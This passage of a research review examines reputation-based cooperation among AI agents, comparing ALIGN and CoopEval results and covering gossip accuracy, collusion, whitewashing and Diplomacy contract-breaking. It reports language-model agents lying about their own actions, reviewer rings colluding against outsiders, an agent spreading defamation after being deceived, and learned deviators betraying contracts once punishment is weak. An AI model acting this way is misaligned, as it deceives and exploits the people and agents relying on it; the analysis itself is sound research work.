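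The offers an agent refuses also matter. An agent that turns down one unit out of ten is defending itself against a bully, whereas one that turns down five is demanding more than an equal share. A log that counts only how often each agent refused gives both the same reputation. If the log also lists the refused offers, partners can tell the two agents apart, much as stern judging distinguishes refusing a cheat from refusing an honest partner. Partners with other options can then avoid the greedy agent, but one that cannot leave still earns more by giving in to it.

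## Why some reputation experiments reach full cooperation and others do not

In ALIGN, agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner cooperated 100% of the time with gossip. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, records of past conduct raised cooperation from 10% to only about 40%. In both experiments, agents had enough to gain from future rounds for cooperation to be an equilibrium.

One possible explanation is that agents cooperate when they work out that a good reputation benefits them, and ALIGN made this easier to see. Another is that praise and blame can trigger habits that language models learned from their training text. The result may also depend on design details, such as who else is in the group and what the record looks like. If habits explain the cooperation, the next generation of models may behave quite differently.

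### ALIGN and CoopEval side by side

| | ALIGN | CoopEval | Which study varied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the future | Discount factor of 0.99 | 0.8 chance of another round | Both |
| Group | Copies of one model | Six models mixed | Neither, for reputation |
| What agents learn about a partner | Public judgements in words | A list of recent moves and payoffs | Both (ALIGN the form, CoopEval the amount) |
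| Games | Donation game, prisoner's dilemma, investment game, market | Prisoner's dilemma, public goods, traveller's dilemma, trust game | Both |
| Benefit to the partner per unit of cost | 5 (donation game and prisoner's dilemma) | 2 (prisoner's dilemma) | Neither |
| Names of the actions | "Cooperate" and "defect" in the donation game | Neutral labels | Neither |
| Advice on checking for equilibria | Yes | No | ALIGN |
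| How an agent acts | Picks an action | Sets a probability for each action | Neither |

The discount factor probably explains little of the gap. In ALIGN, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner cooperated 80% of the time and o4-mini 97%, even with a discount factor of 0.5, well below CoopEval's 0.8. In CoopEval, raising the chance of another round to 0.9 brought no clear improvement.

The choice of game matters more. Zhu and colleagues also ran ALIGN on a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, which is much closer to CoopEval's test than the donation game. The table below shows cooperation averaged over their eight models. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, each act of cooperation adds one point to the pair's total, so a payoff on its 0-to-1 scale is also a cooperation rate.

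| | Average cooperation |
|---|---|
| ALIGN, donation game | 86% |
| ALIGN, prisoner's dilemma | 65% |
| ALIGN, prisoner's dilemma, no advice on equilibria | 56% |
| CoopEval, prisoner's dilemma, best setting tested | 54% |
| CoopEval, prisoner's dilemma, main setting | 36% to 41% |

Without reputation, average cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was also similar, at 12% in ALIGN and 10% in CoopEval. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but much of their apparent disagreement seems to come from comparing ALIGN's best results in its easiest game with CoopEval's average.

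It does not account for DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini, which cooperated at least 93% of the time in all three ALIGN versions in the table. CoopEval also included capable reasoning models, but its groups did much worse.

Mixing models could explain the difference. Copies of one model that all start by cooperating never have to punish anyone, but in a mixed group, a model that reasons well will refuse to cooperate with a known defector, and that refusal goes on its own record. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few uncooperative agents may be enough to disrupt everyone's interactions, because every other agent has to judge each dispute correctly. However, when Zhu and colleagues added one permanent defector to ALIGN, the other agents learned to avoid it and kept cooperating with each other, though an agent that always defects is easier to judge than one that defects occasionally.

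CoopEval also produces occasional defections because agents choose a probability for each action and the software then draws the action at random. An agent that cooperates with 90% probability has a 73% chance of cooperating in all of its first three rounds. If it defects, its partners see the defection but not that it meant to cooperate most of the time. GPT-4o sometimes randomised to stay unpredictable. CoopEval's agents also played 15 rounds, while each agent in these ALIGN games made only four decisions, so a breakdown in cooperation had less time to spread in ALIGN.

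Both prompts include a warning that other agents will learn what an agent did and may respond to it, so the warning cannot explain the gap. The form of the information might explain it. Zhu and colleagues replaced ALIGN's written messages with a single digit, 1 or 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits. Even when the prompt defined 1 as positive and 0 as negative, several models cooperated less than they had with written messages.

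This is good evidence that shared meanings matter to language models. But a single digit carries much less information than CoopEval's list of moves, so this test doesn't show whether ALIGN's agents would have done worse with a full list of actions. Words might help because they make the incentive clearer by explaining what the group expects, or because praise prompts a model to be nice.

### Habits that models bring with them

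A high cooperation rate with gossip doesn't show that reputation caused the cooperation, because a model may cooperate almost as often without gossip. In ALIGN's prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o mini cooperated 95% of the time with gossip and 91% without it, while DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner cooperated 100% of the time with gossip and 0% without it.

CoopEval gave models fewer cues for such habits, since it used neutral action names and a bare list of moves. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the agents' written reasoning into 15 kinds of justification. Self-interest and equilibrium reasoning were common across the mechanisms, and agents almost never mentioned conforming to a social norm. Reciprocity came up occasionally in repeated play but not under reputation. The models apparently did not treat the game as one about earning a good reputation. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's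 written reasons may differ from what actually drives its choice.

In an older experiment, reported in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) held the design fixed and compared three models, all now superseded. Groups of agents running the same model played a donation game over several generations. The agents with the most resources at the end of each generation survived, and newcomers devised their own strategies after seeing the survivors' strategies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups earned much more than Gemini 1.5 Flash groups, which earned more than GPT-4o groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups also earned more when agents could spend resources to punish one another, while the other two models' groups did not benefit.

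Every model had the same payoffs and information, so incentives and design alone cannot explain these differences. The models could have differed in their default behavior or in how well they interpreted the incentives. Results also varied between runs of the same model, as they did in ALIGN.

Zhu and colleagues object that the game was finite, so cooperation was not an equilibrium, and that agents had central access to information about other agents' interactions. The first objection applies only if agents could foresee the last round. If it applies, Claude's success is evidence of habit or of selection between generations, rather than of correct reasoning about the future.

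### Learners that start with no social knowledge

Reinforcement-learning agents offer a cleaner test because they have no training text to draw on. If they discover reputation-based cooperation, incentives are enough.

Q-learning agents failed to reach full cooperation in early experiments by Anastassacos and colleagues, who traced the failure to two problems that a group has to solve together. The agents must learn what existing reputations mean and agree on a rule for assigning new ones. An agent gains little by solving either problem alone.

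They tried two remedies. One was to include some agents with a fixed strategy that steered the rest toward cooperation. The other was an extra reward based on how well an agent's strategy would do against a copy of itself. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, a strategy of helping agents in good standing earns 4 when it and its copy help each other, whereas always defecting earns 0. Combining the remedies stabilised cooperation, but both give the agents part of what they were supposed to discover on their own.

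Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, studied populations divided into a majority and a minority. They calculated which rules for assigning reputations could support cooperation that was fair to both groups, then trained reinforcement-learning agents under such rules. The agents learned to cooperate fairly under fewer rules than the calculation had identified, so a cooperative equilibrium may exist even when agents can't learn to reach it.

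Geng and colleagues moved learners from universal defection to cooperation, but they fixed in advance how agents would respond to a bad reputation. This removes much of the problem of getting agents to act on reputations, since every agent does so from the start.

### How the reciprocity gradient works

Lin and colleagues instead improved the learning method and left the reward unchanged. In their donation game, a donor gives any amount a between 0 and 1, which lowers the donor's reward by ca and raises the recipient's by ba. The recipient then gives the donor a rating σ, also between 0 and 1. Ratings affect the donor's reputation s, which future donors see. The learner does not know in advance whether a high rating is good or bad.

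Standard methods vary the agent's behaviour and look for changes in its total reward, which is why they fail to connect a gift with its delayed benefit. The reciprocity gradient follows the effect link by link instead. If a′ is the amount that a later donor gives the agent, a slightly larger gift now changes the agent's later payoff by

b × (∂a′/∂s) × (∂s/∂σ) × (∂σ/∂a)

per unit given. From right to left, the three fractions measure how much the gift changes the rating, how much the rating changes the reputation, and how much the reputation changes the later donor's generosity.

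For example, suppose each unit given costs the donor c = 1 and benefits the recipient b = 3. Suppose also that the donor's rating rises by 0.9 per unit given, reputation is the average of three ratings, and a later donor gives 0.8 more per unit of reputation. Each later donor then returns 3 × 0.8 × ⅓ × 0.9 = 0.72 per unit the agent gives. One later donor does not repay the gift, but two return 1.44, so the agent should give more.

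The same formula shows how an agent can learn to discriminate. Under stern judging, a gift to a recipient with a bad reputation lowers the donor's rating. This makes the last fraction negative, so the agent learns to give such recipients less.

The full method also counts longer chains, in which a change in one agent's behaviour alters its own reputation, which alters another agent's behaviour, and so on. One backward pass through a complete episode adds up the effects of all these chains. The learner also adjusts how it rates others. Rating an agent brings the learner no direct reward, but it may change how that agent behaves later or how third parties treat it.

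To calculate any of this, the learner needs to know how the others respond, and it cannot see inside them. It therefore repeats these steps:

1. It plays a batch of episodes and records the other agents' gifts and ratings.
2. It fits a model of each agent that predicts those gifts and ratings.
3. It freezes the models and replays the recorded sequence of meetings, with the models in place of the real agents.
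4. It calculates the gradient in this simulated game and updates its own rules for giving and rating several times.
5. It returns to the real agents and collects new data.

### What the learner achieved

The hardest test put one learner in a group with two agents that followed fixed rules. One always defected. The other gave more when its own reputation and its partner's were both high, so the learner had to earn good ratings and give that agent good ratings too. The learner earned 99% of the payoff in a reference case of full cooperation. A version of the learner with direct access to the other agents' rules did no better.

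Four other methods failed on every task that required treating partners differently. In the hardest test, TD3, a standard method for continuous actions, gave almost nothing to anyone. LR2 adds an agent's reputation to its reward and also gave almost nothing, so rewarding a good reputation directly was not enough in this game. The failures occurred in populations chosen because they reward treating partners differently. In most of the classical populations that Lin and colleagues tried, treating everyone alike was the best policy, and all the methods found it.

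The method also worked in larger groups of 5 to 30 agents, where a learner facing stern judges stayed at 93% to 95% of the reference payoff.

Performance fell from 99% to 79% when each pair played only one round of meetings, so that agents could not build a history with the same partner. The learner still adjusted its gifts to the recipient's reputation, but it gave everyone the same rating. The signal for improving its ratings had become five times weaker. The 79% figure is more relevant because ALIGN and CoopEval test whether agents cooperate with changing partners.

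In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the learner also exploited partners in good standing to earn the highest payoff, 5 points. An agent that has learned its incentives accurately will exploit any gaps in the rules as well as cooperate when that raises its payoff.

These results show that a learner with no social knowledge can work out an existing reputation system from its payoffs alone. They don't show that a group of such learners would create one, because the other agents' rules were fixed and already responded to reputation. If no donor acts on reputation, ∂a′/∂s is zero and so is the whole product. Giving then only lowers the learner's payoff, so it stops giving. Learners using this method can therefore still get stuck in universal defection, as Anastassacos and colleagues' agents did.

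### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Lin and colleagues point out that a learner like theirs could join a group of language-model agents as a comparison without language. That would be a useful part of a larger experiment on the prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, using current models and ALIGN's payoffs, for which cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.2. The experiment would vary four things independently:

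- **The future:** a discount factor of 0.99 or 0.1.
- **The vocabulary:** "cooperate" and "defect", or invented names.
- **The record:** judgements in words, or a list of the same agent's moves.
- **The group:** copies of one model, or several models mixed.

This gives 16 combinations, each of which needs a comparison group without reputations. If incentives explain cooperation, it should be high at a discount factor of 0.99 and collapse at 0.1, whatever the vocabulary. If habits explain it, cooperation should depend on the vocabulary and survive at 0.1, as GPT-4o mini's did in ALIGN's donation game. If the design matters most, changing the record or the group should change cooperation substantially even when the discount factor and vocabulary stay the same. The explanations could also combine: judgements in words might help only when the discount factor is high, which would suggest that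 they work by making the incentive easier to see.

A further condition would test the effect of the messages themselves by attaching each one to a randomly chosen agent and telling all the agents so. They would read as much praise and criticism as before, but good conduct would no longer improve an agent's reputation. Selfish agents that understood this would defect, so any cooperation above the level without messages would have to come from habit.

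## Whether agents' reports about one another can be trusted

In ALIGN, a donor's reputation consists of what recipients write about it, and nothing forces them to write the truth. Zhu and colleagues assume truthful reports in their proof that gossip can sustain cooperation. The remaining question is how much lying, silence and error cooperation can survive.

### How accurate gossip has to be

Suppose recipients in the donation game report a defection with probability q, and falsely report a gift as a defection with probability e. After one bad report, nobody helps that donor again. Let V be the value of being a recipient in good standing. Such an agent receives b now and pays c next round. With probability 1 − e it keeps its good name and is back in the same position the round after, so

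V = (b − γc) / (1 − γ²(1 − e)).

A donor that helps keeps its good name with probability 1 − e, and one that refuses keeps it with probability 1 − q. Helping therefore raises the chance of getting V next round by q − e, and it pays if

c ≤ γ(q − e)V.

The incentive to help depends on the gap between q and e. If recipients condemn cooperators as often as defectors, an agent never gains by helping, however much the recipients gossip.

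Take c = 1, b = 3 and γ = 0.9. With no false reports, V is about 11.1, and a q of about 0.10 is enough. Recipients can leave nine in ten defections unreported because a defector loses so much from a single report. With q = 0.8 and e = 0.1, V falls to about 7.7, but the incentive to help is still strong, since the right-hand side is about 4.9. However, an agent that always helps now loses its good standing after ten gifts on average. False reports can therefore take away many cooperators' good standing long before they remove the incentive to cooperate. The calculation assumes that everyone else is still in good standing, so V would fall further as more agents were excluded.

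Some kinds of lies undermine helping more than others. In an example where a fixed share of recipients always lie and the rest always tell the truth, helping remains worthwhile with up to 90% liars if they are flatterers, who report every act as a gift. The limit falls to 63% if they are slanderers, who report every act as a defection, and to 37% if they always report the opposite of what happened. Flattery still harms the donors who go on helping defectors.

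*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* finds a similar asymmetry in three-player games. Mistaken bad labels destabilise cooperation about as much as accidental defections do, because both give a cooperator a bad reputation. With 12 of the 128 most successful pairs of judging rule and strategy, a group in which too few players have good reputations falls into general defection and stays there. This happens only when mistaken bad labels are much more common than mistaken good ones. An occasional undeserved good label helps a group recover.

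### Why agents lie, flatter or say nothing

In Zhu and colleagues' equilibrium, a recipient's report doesn't affect its own payoff, so even a small side benefit could lead the recipient to lie. An agent that competes with the donor may gain from slandering it. Two agents that praise each other may both attract more help. If players report on each other, as in ALIGN's prisoner's dilemma, a victim might praise a defector or keep quiet to avoid a bad report in return.

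Reinforcement-learning agents can learn such uses of gossip from their rewards. Lin and colleagues' learner chose its ratings of others to increase its own later payoff. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes COOPER, a system in which agents learn both how to judge others and how to act on those judgments. Unlike Lin and colleagues' learner, a COOPER agent shares with its neighbours the same opinions it acts on, so it cannot misreport them.

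Language models also make false reports for no obvious gain, even when their prompts don't ask them to lie. In one ALIGN run, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had just defected. In another, Qwen3-235B condemned a donor for defecting when the donor had just given, and advised everyone to stop helping it.

Many reports on defectors were mild rather than false. In the donation game, the four models that Zhu and colleagues class as chat models mostly commented neutrally on defection, while the reasoning models mostly criticised it. A neutral comment can still tell readers that the donor defected, so it doesn't necessarily lower q. The difference was small in the prisoner's dilemma, where reasoning models used a negative tone for 43% of defections and chat models for 38%.

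### How honest observers come to disagree

Two observers can report honestly and still give the same agent opposite reputations. Suppose Ann thinks Bob is good and Carl thinks he is bad, because each has seen him with a different partner. Dana then refuses to help Bob. Under stern judging, Ann thinks Dana is bad and Carl thinks she is good. If Dana had helped Bob, Ann would think she is good and Carl would think she is bad.

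Under stern judging, observers who disagree about a recipient always end up disagreeing about the donor too. Under simple standing they do so only when the donor refuses to help, and under image scoring they never do. This helps explain why Pires and colleagues found that private opinions ruined cooperation under stern judging but did less harm under norms close to image scoring.

Gossip can reconcile agents' differing opinions. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, cites a theoretical result that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable when individuals' opinions are statistically independent. In Wu's system, reinforcement-learning agents average their opinions with those of agents within a set distance. Wu warns that a group may then agree on a wrong opinion. Averaging also makes the group vulnerable to lies, because agents that have seen nothing start with an opinion of zero. If one agent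 in a group of ten saw a good deed and another lies about it, their opinions can cancel out and leave the group with no opinion.

Language models can also be biased judges even when they have no stake in the outcome. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 agents set each other questions and graded the answers. Their grades closely followed the accuracy of the answers on two standard tests, but they also depended on whether the grader could see who wrote an answer, on the order of presentation and on how severe the grader was.

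### Colluders, lying donors and one-digit reports in ALIGN

Zhu and colleagues tested ALIGN by adding two colluders that always defected, praised each other and made false complaints about everyone else. With most of the eight models, the regular agents still earned more than the colluders. Capable agents compared the public log with their own experience, discounted the invented complaints and helped the colluders less.

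That result is encouraging, but a comparison of earnings doesn't show how much cooperation the group lost. The colluders were also easy to expose, because they cheated every partner outside their pact. An agent that helped everyone and lied only about its rivals would give its partners much less reason to distrust it.

In another test, donors could publish their own account of what they had done. Recipients still reported, so a donor who lied risked contradiction. The table compares the results with those for ordinary gossip and for Zhu and colleagues' one-digit messages, with and without an agreed meaning. All figures are percentages for the donation game at γ = 0.99.

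| | Cooperation: ordinary gossip | Cooperation: donors also report | Donors' reports that were true | Cooperation: digit, meaning agreed | Cooperation: digit, no agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| o4-mini | 98 | 94 | 97 | 99 | 20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99 | 92 | 91 | 100 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94 | 73 | 88 | 100 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60 | 71 | 90 | 47 | 26 |
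| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73 | 22 | 49 | 56 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94 | 15 | 15 | 81 | 10 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69 | 0 | 36 | 36 | 19 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that ALIGN still promotes cooperation for most models when donors can lie about themselves. Five of the eight models cooperated at least 71% of the time, but cooperation collapsed in the other three, all of which had cooperated in most rounds under ordinary gossip. Llama 4 Maverick told the truth exactly as often as it helped, as one would expect if it always claimed to have helped.

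Qwen3-235B never helped and lied about it 64% of the time. One of its donors expected the recipient to expose the lie, but reasoned that other agents would not know which account to believe and that keeping one unit for certain was worth the risk. Because every donor refused, nobody earned anything. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini did best, and their donors reasoned that they would lose more in future help by defecting than they would gain.

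In the self-report test, each group consisted of copies of one model, so the test shows whether a model tends to lie, but not how an honest model would fare among models that lie.

The digits show that a true report is useless if nobody can interpret it. When the digits had no agreed meaning, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 99% to 20%. One of its donors argued that signals nobody can interpret cannot bring future help. Listeners who can't tell good reports from bad ones treat both alike, which has the same effect as q = e in the condition above.

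### Rings that praise members and mark down outsiders

*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.7-Flash, in a setting where false reports can directly benefit the reporter. Fifty agents submit papers to a simulated conference and review each other's work for ten rounds. Each paper gets four reviewers, and the conference accepts the 27% with the highest average scores. A reviewer can give its honest score, mark a rival's paper down by two levels or give an ally's paper the top score. Each false score has a 1% chance of an audit, which leads to a two-round suspension.

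Ten of the agents belonged to two rings of five. Ring members gave their allies' papers the top score 94% to 98% of the time. They also marked down outsiders' papers far more often than other reviewers did:

| Share of chances to mark down a rival that reviewers took | Outside a ring | In a ring, counting the ring's acceptances | In a ring, counting only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12% | 75% | 39% |
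| Qwen3.7-Flash | 13% | 30% | 26% |

A ring of reviewers that wants as many acceptances as possible has a good reason to mark down other people's papers, because marking down one that would have been accepted frees a place. A lone reviewer's own paper will seldom get that place, but a ring of five is about five times as likely to get it for one of its papers, at the same risk of an audit.

This does not explain the last column, where Li and colleagues told ring members to count only their own papers. Under that instruction, simulated agents that just calculated their expected payoff marked down rivals about equally often inside and outside rings (14% and 17%), so membership itself seems to have made the language models more hostile to outsiders. However, the prompts listed false scores among the permitted options, so the rates don't show how often these models would lie if the prompts didn't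 mention that option.

A collusion ring's power depends on how often its members review one another. Li and colleagues measured this with payoff-calculating agents in a pool of 10,000 reviewers. When the conference assigned reviewers at random, a paper from a ring of 20 had less than a 1% chance of being assigned to an ally, and the ring got 0.24% of its papers accepted through collusion. When the conference granted 30% of allies' requests to review each other, the share accepted through collusion rose to 71%, and enlarging the pool no longer helped. The conference would have to grant fewer than 0.55% of such requests to keep a paper's chance of being assigned to an ally below 10%.

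The same problem could arise with partner choice. Choosing partners helps cooperators avoid cheats, but if partners also report on each other, colluders can choose one another and collect as much praise as they like. Ignoring extreme reports is only a partial remedy. In pools of 50, dropping each paper's highest and lowest scores removed 31% of a colluding ring's advantage.

### Rumours that change as agents pass them on

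ALIGN's public log preserves each recipient's own words. When agents retell a report instead, errors accumulate. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) models this as a chain in which each agent may alter the message or permanently lose it. The model treats misunderstandings and deliberate distortions the same way.

Suppose each retelling has a 5% chance of turning a good report into a bad one or the reverse. The gap q − e then shrinks by a tenth with each retelling. If the original reports are always accurate, the gap is 0.59 after five retellings and 0.21 after fifteen. With c = 1, b = 3 and γ = 0.9, an agent still gains by helping after five retellings but not after fifteen. By then, about 40% of good deeds are reported to the listener as defections.

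Experiments confirm that language models distort what they relay. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) summarises earlier work in which chains of models altered texts while translating them and accuracy in multi-stage tasks collapsed within five stages. Most of this work doesn't use facts that a program can check, so it provides no error rate for the condition above.

How much agents distort a message may also depend on their instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that experimenters often tell agents to relay a message "as accurately as possible", which may make rumours seem more stable. It compares that instruction with a plain request to pass the message on, using chains of 15 agents.

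A single deceived agent can spread a false story to many readers. In a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher impersonated an agent's owner, invented an emergency and told the agent to spread a defamatory accusation against a named person. The agent emailed the accusation to its entire mailing list and beyond, and tried to post it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. This is one case, so it doesn't show how often such deceptions succeed.

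### What cross-checking can catch

An agent can check some reports against its own experience. A donor knows what it gave, so it can recognise slander against itself. A recipient knows what its donor did and can compare that with others' reports about that donor.

Gossip is most useful for judging strangers, but an agent has no experience of them to check it against. Catching another agent in a lie helps only by casting doubt on the liar's other reports. In a large population, an agent will have dealt with very few of the agents whose reports it reads.

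An agent can also compare several reports about the same stranger, which works as long as most reporters are honest. In a hypothetical group of nine agents paired at random, the honest agents always help and report truthfully, while the colluders behave like the two in ALIGN.

| Colluders among the nine | Good reports about a colluder | Good reports about an honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 75% |
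| 3 | 25% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 37.5% |

Once colluders are in the majority, they have better records than the honest agents. An honest member can still tell that the complaints about itself are false, but a newcomer who trusts the majority will help the colluders. Zhu and colleagues tested only two colluders, so their result doesn't show how many it would take for real models to start failing.

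Agents that detect a liar must also decide how to respond. *What Matters Most in Supporting Cooperation* (2023) simulates 200 agents that follow fixed rules and initially cooperate about half the time. When all of them report every partner as a defector and listeners believe the reports, cooperation disappears. It also disappears when listeners recognise the slander and refuse to cooperate with the slanderers, because those refusals are themselves defections.

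Cooperation stays near its starting level if listeners keep a separate reputation for each agent as a gossiper, ignore reports from known slanderers, and still cooperate with those slanderers. But this works only if listeners can recognise slander. The simulation sets how often they recognise it and doesn't model how they would do so.

RepuNet, by Ren and colleagues, does not clearly separate an agent's reputation as a partner from its reputation as a source of gossip. Its listeners weigh the gossiper's general reputation, so they may believe an agent that treats its partners well but lies about its rivals.

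## Agents that keep their word until breaking it pays

In reputation milking, an agent earns a good reputation honestly and then exploits the partners who rely on it. Accurate reports do not protect against this, because until its first breach the agent has the same record as one that will never cheat. Partners can, however, work out when cheating would benefit the agent.

### When honesty pays

Suppose an honest agent earns 4 a round, and a cheat earns 6 a round until the other agents exclude it, then nothing. If they exclude it after one round, the cheat earns 6 in total. An honest agent keeps earning 4 every round, which has a present value of 4/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Honesty therefore earns at least as much as cheating when γ is at least 1/3.

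News often travels more slowly than that. If the cheat gets three further rounds before exclusion, it earns 6 four times, and honesty pays when

6(1 − γ⁴)/(1 − γ) ≤ 4/(1 − γ), or γ⁴ ≥ 1/3.

The threshold rises to about 0.76. With ten rounds of cheating before exclusion, it is about 0.90.

The agent's earlier honesty doesn't affect this calculation. If nothing changes, the agent never cheats when γ is above the threshold and cheats at once when γ is below it. An agent that calculates this way will therefore switch from honesty to cheating only if its situation changes, for example because the game is about to end or its partners can no longer punish it.

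A sudden large stake is another such change. Suppose one deal is K times the usual size, so that an honest agent earns 4K from it and a cheat earns 6K. Cheating gains 2K now and loses 4 a round from the next round on, which is worth 4γ/(1 − γ) today. Honesty pays only if

K ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9, the limit is 18 times the size of an ordinary deal. An agent that would never cheat on ordinary deals will cheat on one that is 20 times as large, because it gains 40 and loses only 36 in future earnings. It would also cheat in a known last round, where it has no future earnings to lose. Partners who see the large deal coming can refuse it or split it into smaller ones. A permanent increase in stakes is less dangerous, because the agent's future earnings grow along with the gain from cheating.

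### Coming back under a new name

Exclusion also has to last. Suppose an excluded agent can return at once under a new name by paying a fee F. It gains 2 by cheating now and pays F next round, so honesty pays when

F ≥ 2/γ.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the fee must be at least 2.2 to deter cheating. If the agent can cheat for four rounds before being excluded, the fee must be about 10.5. With no fee, the agent does better by cheating, however much it values future rewards.

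Honest newcomers also have to pay the fee, and they will join only if it is no more than their future earnings of 4/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 those earnings are 40, well above the smallest fee that deters cheats. The gap shrinks as γ falls, and at γ = 1/3 the two amounts are equal.

In research on file-sharing networks, whitewashing means leaving a network and rejoining under a new identity to escape a bad reputation. *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (2011) proposes giving newcomers a reputation just low enough that a member loses more by leaving and rejoining than it gains from a fresh start. *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network* (2013) reports a proof by Friedman and colleagues that when new identities are easy to obtain, treating every newcomer as a defector is better than any other policy. It also cites a later result that the policy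 is worthwhile only if turnover is high.

Lower earnings for newcomers work like a fee spread over several rounds, but they are a weaker deterrent for agents that are still new. Suppose newcomers earn 3 instead of 4 in each of their first three rounds, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An established agent that starts again then loses about 2.7, enough to keep it honest. But a newcomer that cheats in its first round and starts again loses only one round's progress, worth about 0.8. So partners also have to trust newcomers with less at first and increase the amount gradually.

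*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this problem for AI agents that sell services under identities they can abandon. In the model, a better reputation and a longer track record bring an agent more business. At any point the agent can take part of the value that customers have entrusted to it and start again from a worse position. A good reputation therefore gives the agent more to lose and more to steal. Gatta et al. stress that an agent that starts again must spend time winning back customers, so reputation can still deter cheating where a new account costs almost nothing. The deterrent is weak if the agent can rebuild its business quickly.

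### Diplomacy agents that could break their contracts

The most detailed experiment on the timing of betrayal predates the current language models. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, trying to capture most of its supply centres. Players negotiate before each turn, then all move at once. They need one another's help to advance, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

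The agents had learned to play without communicating, first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. Kramár and colleagues froze that learning and added a procedure for agreeing on contracts about the next turn. They tested two kinds:

- **Peace contracts.** Neither side may attack the other's territory or help anyone else to do so.
- **Full contracts.** The two sides fix every move that each will make.

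An agent chose a contract by simulating the next turn and estimating how each deal would change the players' chances of winning. It proposed peace if that raised its own chances. With full contracts, it looked for the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains, which favours balanced deals that the other side is likely to accept.

When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not. With peace contracts, the advantage was at most 56%.

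The researchers then allowed agents to break their contracts. A simple deviator signed a contract and then chose its move as if it had not signed. A conditional deviator assumed that its partner would keep the contract and looked for the best response, such as an attack on a province the partner had promised to leave undefended. Against agents that always kept their contracts and never reacted to a breach, deviators won almost three times as often in the best cases.

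### What punishment changed

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Binary negotiators refused to make any more deals with an agent that had broken a contract with them. Sanctioning agents went further and, for the rest of the game, chose the moves that maximised their own estimated chance of winning minus the deviator's. Such an agent would give up one percentage point of its own chances to take three from the deviator. Both kinds behaved like ordinary negotiators until someone cheated them, so they kept the benefits of cooperation among themselves.

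The effect depended on how many agents punished deviators. The number of conditional deviators ranged from one to six out of seven players. Binary negotiators greatly reduced the deviators' advantage, but when there were few binary negotiators, deviators could still win more often than they did. Sanctioning agents were a stronger defence. When they outnumbered the deviators, the deviators won much less often than the sanctioning agents.

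Each agent punished only breaches of its own contracts, so agents retaliated directly and did not share reputations. This worked against these deviators partly because they broke a contract whenever they saw even a slight gain, which turned other agents against them early.

The learned deviator was more patient. Each turn it estimated how much it would gain immediately by breaking a contract and how strongly the other players could retaliate. It kept every contract until the gain was above one threshold and the opponents' strength was below another. From then on it behaved like a conditional deviator. The researchers tuned the two thresholds for games against six sanctioning agents, with more than 40,000 games for each setting. The best settings gave these results:

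| | Peace contracts | Full contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games with a breach that the deviator won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Win rate compared with a sanctioning agent's | 1.7% higher | 1.0% higher |

The thresholds correspond to the two quantities in the earlier sums, the immediate gain from cheating and the loss that follows. The deviator kept its word for about four fifths of the game because its opponents could still punish it, and broke it once they could do little. It won 53% of games after a breach, compared with about 14% for an average player in a seven-player game, but it might have won many of those games anyway because its opponents were already weak.

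Punishment therefore made the agents almost entirely truthful, but the punishing population was only close to an equilibrium. The learned deviator did slightly better than the sanctioning agents, so a sanctioning agent that kept learning would have reason to copy it and break contracts late in the game. Punishing also diverts an agent from winning. As breaches became more common, agents would do better to stop punishing, which would make breaches even more rewarding. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents likewise never learned to punish defectors when punishing reduced their own reward.

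The deviator's small advantage may also understate the problem. The researchers tuned only two numbers and kept the rest of its play fixed, so a more flexible learner might have found better times to break an agreement. On the other hand, each game was independent. Kramár and colleagues suggest that playing repeatedly against the same opponents, or tracking conduct across games, would strengthen the incentive to cooperate, because a breach in one game could then have consequences in later ones.

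### Broken promises by language models

Language models can play Diplomacy with ordinary messages and no special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tracked the promises of four models, all now superseded, over eight games each. The models broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi-K2) of their promises.

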